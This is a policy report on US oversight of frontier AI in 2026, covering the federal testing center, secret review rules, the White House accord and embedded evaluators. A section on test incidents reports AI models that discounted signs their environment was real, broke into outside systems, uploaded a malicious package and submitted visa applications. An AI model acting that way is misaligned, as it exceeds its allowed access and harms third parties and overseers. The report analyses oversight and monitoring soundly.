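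There is a good security reason to keep the tests and the threshold secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to see how that reason applies to the rest of the framework, which is supposed to cover how officials protect a company's secrets, what they may do with a model and which partners get early access. Publishing those rules would give little help to an attacker, and it would let outsiders judge whether the terms favour the companies that commented on them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

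One reported provision shows why outsiders want to see the text. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption suits Nvidia, which sells chips to the many businesses that run such models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open models and met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the briefing, which Nvidia staff attended. This does not establish that Nvidia asked for the exemption or that officials granted it to help the company. Open models were less capable than the leading American models at the time, which is a plausible reason for leaving them out. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so if open models reach the threshold, a review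 before release would matter more for them than for models that a company can switch off.

On 9 September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework and have officials develop it transparently (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays the coalition's complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. In the usual bootleggers-and-Baptists argument, small rivals know the rules but cannot afford to comply, whereas here they may not know the rules. The disadvantage is probably slight for a startup whose models are far from the threshold, and more serious for one that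 is approaching it or hopes to become a trusted partner.

Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

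## The US federal testing body, from AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

When the June 2026 order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of secret tests for frontier models, the Commerce Department already had an office that tested them. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

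The center evaluates what models can do in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry, tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, and writes voluntary guidance. It can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot block a release, whatever the results. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the same gap in the testing set up by the June order, where a developer that disagrees with officials can apparently release its model anyway. It adds that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority with the power to license models.

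### From safety institute to point of contact

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023, following President Biden's executive order on AI. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, recalls that the order also invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order used it to require companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute, whose testing was voluntary for companies, remained.

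The institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes two memoranda that set terms for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements jointly with its British counterpart. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments".

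In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The new remit kept more of the old one than his statement suggests. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, now focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models.

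Lutnick gave CAISI two further jobs that are harder to combine with testing. CAISI became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. This lets a developer with an unreleased model deal with one office instead of several, and it helps testers, who need to talk often with the engineers who built the model. But a contact point succeeds only while companies keep calling, and a damaging finding may make them call less. Groll and O'Halloran's review of lobbying models describes the same pressure on any agency that depends on information companies are free to withhold.

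The other job was to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This seems to conflict more directly with testing. If CAISI found that an American model gave real help to someone making a chemical weapon, the finding would be strong evidence for a foreign government that wanted to regulate the model.

CAISI kept evaluating models and published a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek, though it had been expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that both companies had made concrete security improvements because of tests that CAISI ran with the UK institute. This is the best public evidence that voluntary testing makes models safer,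 but it comes from NIST and the companies' own blog posts, and a company is more likely to announce a flaw it has fixed than one it has decided not to fix.

### What companies hand over

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from across the government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allowed for testing in classified settings, although Lutnick's 2025 statement had assigned CAISI only unclassified evaluations.

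Developers "frequently" supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little about a model's dangerous abilities when it is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Without the refusals, they can measure those abilities, which are roughly what an attacker who got around the safeguards could use.

"Frequently" also means that developers do not always do this. Under a voluntary system, a company could supply only the version with its refusals in place, deliver a model too late for thorough testing, or change it after the tests. It could also withhold a powerful model that it uses internally and does not plan to sell. The existence of these options is not evidence that any company has used them. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security nonprofit, told Goldman that his group had identified 23 security risks inside the "black box"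 of frontier models, where only the vendors manage them. McGraw wants regulators to open the box. Testing a model from the outside, even without its safeguards, would miss some of those risks.

It is unclear whether the companies' terms have become easier or harder. NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs". Neither statement listed the changes, so the old and new terms cannot be compared. By 11 May the Commerce Department had taken the announcement of the May agreements off its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

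Scale AI, a company that builds systems for testing AI, also helps the center with the tests themselves. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025, and in October 2026 Scale published the first result, a benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 expert-curated chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and their willingness to answer did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits.

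Scale's Max Fenkell said that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that the idea for the partnership came from the company's early contacts with the institute. He also said Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale therefore has a commercial interest in how much testing the government does and who builds the tests. That interest does not necessarily bias the questions, and Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train their models on it. But a government that buys its tests and borrows the models has less expertise of its own to check either.

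### Why OpenAI wants a larger testing body

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored H.R. 9363, which would establish the center in law and give it $20 million a year. He told a House hearing in July that it would probably need closer to $100 million. In June he had proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know how much the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment.

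Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that the center needed more money. The center wants to hire people who can earn much more at AI companies, and he hoped to bring them in for "tours of duty". This would reduce one kind of dependence but increase another, because people on short postings may expect to return to the companies whose models they tested.

OpenAI had asked for a stronger CAISI a month before the hearing. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the center the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Its *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* lists the requirements, including permanent legal authority and funding, freedom to hire on competitive terms, and access to classified computers. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and might later certify private assessors. But "the goal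 is not to create a regulator that approves or blocks deployments", and developers would still decide whether to release their models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took both requests to Congress the same week. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that required approvals could reduce OpenAI's profits if they delayed new models or forced changes to them, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* interprets the package as a bargain in which the government gains the capacity to find problems but no veto.

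On that interpretation, a well-funded tester is OpenAI's alternative to a licence. This resembles what Yew and Judge call backburning, in which a company supports milder oversight to make stricter rules seem unnecessary. The June order gave the NSA a leading role in evaluating the risks of frontier models, but OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to have that job, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI had worked with those scientists since 2024 and had already used their findings to fix its products. A favourable government evaluation could also reassure customers and investors, and the company would only have to provide access and staff time.

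OpenAI's request for more CAISI funding is weak evidence of capture, though. Obernolte, Lofgren, Kratsios and the conservative America First Policy Institute also wanted more. The money would let CAISI hire people who can tell when a company's explanation is wrong, which would make it less dependent on the companies. A developer that wanted a compliant tester would do better to keep it underfunded. OpenAI's interests and the public's are more likely to diverge over the veto. Whether the lack of a veto hurts the public depends on how well a government would use one, and the administration's treatment of CAISI in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it would use one well.

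### Changes of director and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He reportedly lasted four days. The White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

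The official version gives no reason, so it does not contradict the Post's. The timing supports the Post's version, because the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused it unrestricted use of its models. The reported objection was only to Anthropic, which looks more like a quarrel with one company than a rule about conflicts of interest. There is a respectable argument against appointing someone straight from a company that the center tests, but it would apply equally to OpenAI, where Burns had also worked. The objection may also make the center's hiring problem worse, since few people outside the frontier developers have worked on the most advanced models, and candidates from Anthropic now have reason to expect opposition to their appointment.

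Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official who had spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE, took over but resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be the "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

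In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The instruction came amid fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and share results inside the government. Some officials objected that the June order was giving work that CAISI already did to a new group.

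As with the unpublished review framework, security justifies keeping some details secret, but not everything. CAISI could publish its conclusions without its methods, or delay a report until developers had fixed the flaws. Officials had described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the order. The order's deadline for the review framework passed in August, and as of November the center was still not publishing evaluations.

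Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, protested on 26 June in a letter asking Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mostly on commercial grounds, saying that CAISI's reports helped businesses avoid unsafe products by comparing Chinese models with American ones and exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. The letter did not mention the public's interest in knowing about dangers in American models.

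The center has continued to publish guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions during training or testing. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. On 24 November it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on how to measure uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Such guidance can improve companies' tests of their own models, but it gives outsiders no information about how a particular model performed.

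### Dependence on industry or control by politicians

Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, and CAISI became CAISSI. He also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identifies its head as the official who oversees the intelligence agencies.

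On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former government officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The story also put CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

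Dependence on industry explains only part of the center's weakness. It limits what the center can examine, because companies decide which models to submit and in what form. But the Biden administration's institute also depended on voluntary access, so this dependence does not explain what changed in 2026. The companies also did not clearly gain from the halt to publication. It spared American developers the risk of an embarrassing report, but it also ended official reports on the weaknesses of their Chinese competitors. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the halt became public, and according to the reporting, the instruction came from officials, not companies.

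Political control fits the events of 2026 better. The White House objected to Burns, senior officials stopped the reports, and the informal reporting line runs to the White House. Competition between officials for control probably also contributed. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Neither man ran CAISI, but both had an interest in who controlled the testing.

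Political control could still give industry a way to influence the center. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to technology companies. David Sacks had shown in May how much a call to the president could achieve, and a company that failed to persuade NIST's scientists could try the same. Others argued that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change while the evaluations stay unpublished.

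## Voluntary company commitments and the White House accord of September 2026

CAISSI's tests and the review that Trump ordered in June 2026 are both voluntary, so most of what the US government asks of frontier developers depends on the developers' promises.

Voluntary pledges suit both presidents and companies. A president can announce one quickly, without a vote in Congress, which has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group proposed spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it. A company that signs a pledge often helps choose the wording and faces no fine for breaking it. If its rivals sign too, it can hope they will bear the same costs.

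Voluntary commitments can also benefit the public. When the first pledges appeared in 2023, nobody knew which tests would reveal a dangerous model, and a pledge is easier to rewrite than a statute. Pledges can also carry legal risk for companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might pursue a developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit, though probably not one that interpreted a vague promise in its own favor.

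### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on significant new models. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering the same issues came into force, but Congress has still not passed any.

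The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on paper. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a model's risks were intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company set its own thresholds and could withhold sensitive commercial information if it judged that publication would do disproportionate harm.

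Researchers have since scored both sets of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* graded the 16 companies that had joined the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept that commitment. It does not prove that the company broke it, because a company may protect its weights well without disclosing that it does.

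*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria were stricter than what the companies had agreed to, so a low score is not a breach. But a company could have scored 52 percent just by copying the best practices already in its competitors' frameworks.

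When Google was accused of breaking its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody had the authority to decide whether it had. Google made the model publicly available in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and it had earlier described the March version as experimental. The 2023 commitments call for reports on significant public releases and the Seoul text calls for transparency, but neither sets a deadline or specifies whether an experimental version that anyone can use counts as a release.

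### Models that broke out of their tests

Accidents in the summer of 2026 made the subject more urgent. To measure how well a model can hack, testers usually give it a target inside an isolated network. In four incidents Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, testers told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

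Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the configuration. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered companies' systems during tests. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation in September because an OpenAI system had hacked into another AI company.

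These incidents happened during testing, so a government review just before release would have come too late to prevent them. The companies themselves disclosed much of what the public knows about the incidents. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

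### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a White House lunch on 29 September. Four were chief executives: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. The other two were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

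Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some with the administration on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

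| Layer | What each company promises | Dates agreed in December | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How much risk is too much |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
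| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what they may see and when they must finish |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee and the chief executive disagree |

The accord goes further than the June order in some respects. The order's tests measure only hacking ability, and its review window opens when a model is nearly ready for partners. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, and it applies during training, when a company can still change what it is building.

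In the third layer, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". This wording is weaker than it first appears, because a company could pass with controls intended to do very little. The accord gives auditors no outside standard to compare the controls with. The companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will help write the standards.

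Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could accept a narrow scope, or assess controls it had helped design, and still issue a favourable report. Two developers could then satisfy the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter qualifications for auditors would probably bring it business. But anyone can check that the definitions are missing without relying on her word.

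Financial auditing suggests what those definitions might look like. Companies pay their own financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But US law restricts what else an auditor may sell to a client, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, while AI auditors have no equivalent. Desai, however, warns that a process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market.

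The board committee has a similar weakness, although it could matter a great deal at a company whose executives ignore their own staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them. At Meta, though, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so independent directors keep their seats only as long as he wants them to.

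### Who watches over the accord

The accord does not appoint anyone to enforce it. Trump told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 4 October he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Its members report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

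Trump gave the force two tasks, to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October, the force had adopted a charter, begun work under a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

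Congress did not create the force, and a company that misses one of the December deadlines breaks no law. The warning may still have some effect, because the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June. But nothing guarantees that officials will use such informal power for safety.

The force also has personal links to the industry. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, before he joined the administration. According to the Associated Press, Trump said that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. The meeting that set the December deadlines was between officials and the six companies.

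### Did the companies choose self-policing?

In mid-September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk were all publicly asking for more government oversight, which complicates the impression that the accord gave industry a pledge in place of a law. Trump led the opposition and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News. Two weeks later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk signed the accord, which gave the government no new powers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when the accord was published.

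Trump's own dislike of regulation therefore best explains why the accord is voluntary, but this does not rule out company influence. A chief executive risks little by making a general request for oversight when the president has already ruled it out, and OpenAI had told Congress in June that it did not want required approvals. AI executives also had unusual access. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, and Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres. Such gifts may help to explain who was included, but not why Trump refused the oversight that OpenAI's chief executive was publicly requesting.

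The approaching midterm elections gave Trump a further reason to sign a pledge. Voters were worried about AI and opposition to data centres was growing, and a pledge let him respond without writing any rules. Supporters and critics of regulation interpreted it differently from the start. Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who had helped to delay the June order, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. The text allows both readings, since it includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

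### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already gone further than the accord requires by giving outside researchers continuing access to their work. The terms of that access show what an independent assessment can depend on. They are described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

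| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can change | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

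Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside a large bank. The comparison holds for access, because an evaluator who has an employee's access can read internal discussions and notice a problem that nobody would have thought to include in a report. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

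METR has shown that it will criticise its host, Anthropic. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

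The review also shows how redaction limits public scrutiny. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could report this opinion, but readers could not check it against the examples. Some secrecy is reasonable here too, but under both arrangements the company decides how much to withhold.

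Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

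The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. An employee could break a legitimate confidentiality rule while discussing safety with an approved evaluator, but a company could also enforce such a rule selectively. OpenAI admitted METR as an embedded assessor a month later, which shows that it did not object to METR as such. That decision fits both accounts, because a formal arrangement lets a company decide which conversations are authorised. Even if OpenAI acted properly, its remaining staff may now hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward.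 Auditors under the accord would face the same problem, because none of the four layers protects employees who speak to them.

### When companies ask for binding rules

Some people in the industry want the government to do more than sign pledges. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The companies themselves did not sign it, and it asked for a way to slow AI down rather than for a particular law.

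In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what legislation might contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture".

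Sacks charges that a leading company wants rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Under the definitions set out by Carpenter and Moss, and by Wei and colleagues, the charge is premature because no legislature has adopted the plan. Sacks may still be right about what would happen if Congress did. The way to test his charge is to ask who would pay for each proposal.

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Likely effect on competition |
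|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risk assessments | Every covered developer, in staff time | A small advantage for companies that already write them |
| Outside testing | Every covered developer, in fees and delay | An advantage for companies with established evaluators, if evaluators are scarce |
| Evaluators inside companies | Developers that have not yet admitted any | An advantage for Anthropic and OpenAI |
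| Government power to block training | Developers attempting the riskiest training | The leading companies are the most exposed |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Developers with a much stronger new model | Depends on how the law defines "much stronger" |

The first three proposals give Sacks's charge some support because they would turn what Anthropic already does into a legal duty. This is the milder advantage that one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. The shortage of evaluators could matter more than the fees. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a newcomer required to find an evaluator of similar quality might wait months. A government could reduce this advantage by paying to train more evaluators, or by letting CAISSI test newcomers' models.

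Anthropic's request for a government power to block training is much harder to explain as a self-interested attempt to gain protection from rivals. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies to need permission. It also has more reason than its competitors to fear how this administration would use the power, because the Pentagon has declared it a supply-chain risk.

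The waiting period could help or hurt the leading developer, depending on how the law measured a new model's improvement. If the law compared the model with the best one then in use anywhere, the leader would do most of the waiting, and its competitors would have time to catch up. If the law compared it with the same company's previous model, a smaller developer that made a big improvement would also have to wait, even if its new model was no better than what Anthropic already had. A company that made two such jumps in a year would spend 120 to 180 days, or between a third and half of the year, unable to use its newest model for research on the next. Foreign developers would not have to wait at all unless their own governments agreed to similar rules.

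A better argument for Sacks is that a slowdown could help all the leading companies. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to spend less. A compulsory delay would let each of them spend less without falling behind a domestic rival, while customers would wait longer for better models and Nvidia might sell fewer chips. Stigler thought industries wanted similar benefits from the state. A shared benefit would also explain why competitors backed Amodei's call in September, although their support for a slowdown does not mean they accept every proposal he made in November.

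But the same delay would give outsiders time to test a model before it helped to build a more powerful one, which is the public benefit Amodei claims for it. Whether the public would gain more than it lost depends on how dangerous the models are, not on whether Anthropic would profit. Investors might not welcome the delay, either. Anthropic's leaked prospectus describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, and a company with that ambition has a lot to lose if the government can stop its training.

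## The campaign to override US state AI laws

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. Since 2025 the White House, some members of Congress and part of the AI industry have tried to override such laws through federal preemption. The US Constitution gives valid federal law priority over state law, so Congress can replace state rules with its own. It can set a national minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or a standard that they may not exceed (a ceiling). It can also forbid state rules without replacing them, as the first attempts would have done.

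### The argument for one national rule

A developer usually sells the same model in every state. Suppose one state gives it three days to report a dangerous incident and another gives it fifteen, and the two define an incident differently. The company has to follow both laws, and it may apply the stricter one everywhere because that is simpler. Legislators in one large state then set policy for people who cannot vote them out. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made a similar case for uniform federal standards in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

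The burden of differing state laws is real but easy to exaggerate. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. But most bills never become law, and this count includes simple disclosure rules and bans on new data centres, which do not regulate how models are built. Filing two similar reports costs a frontier developer very little compared with a training run. The costs would matter more to a small company selling in many states, or to any company if one state required something that another prohibited.

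A strict national law would give companies uniform rules just as a weak one would. A company that objects only to conflicting rules should therefore be willing to accept either.

### Three attempts in 2025

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the bill, but in July the Senate voted separately on the ban and removed it, 99 to 1. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts and a sponsor of rival legislation, recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that the White House then tried to put the same ban into a defence bill, which also failed. Congress was under pressure to pass both bills, and such bills can carry through a measure too unpopular to pass by itself.

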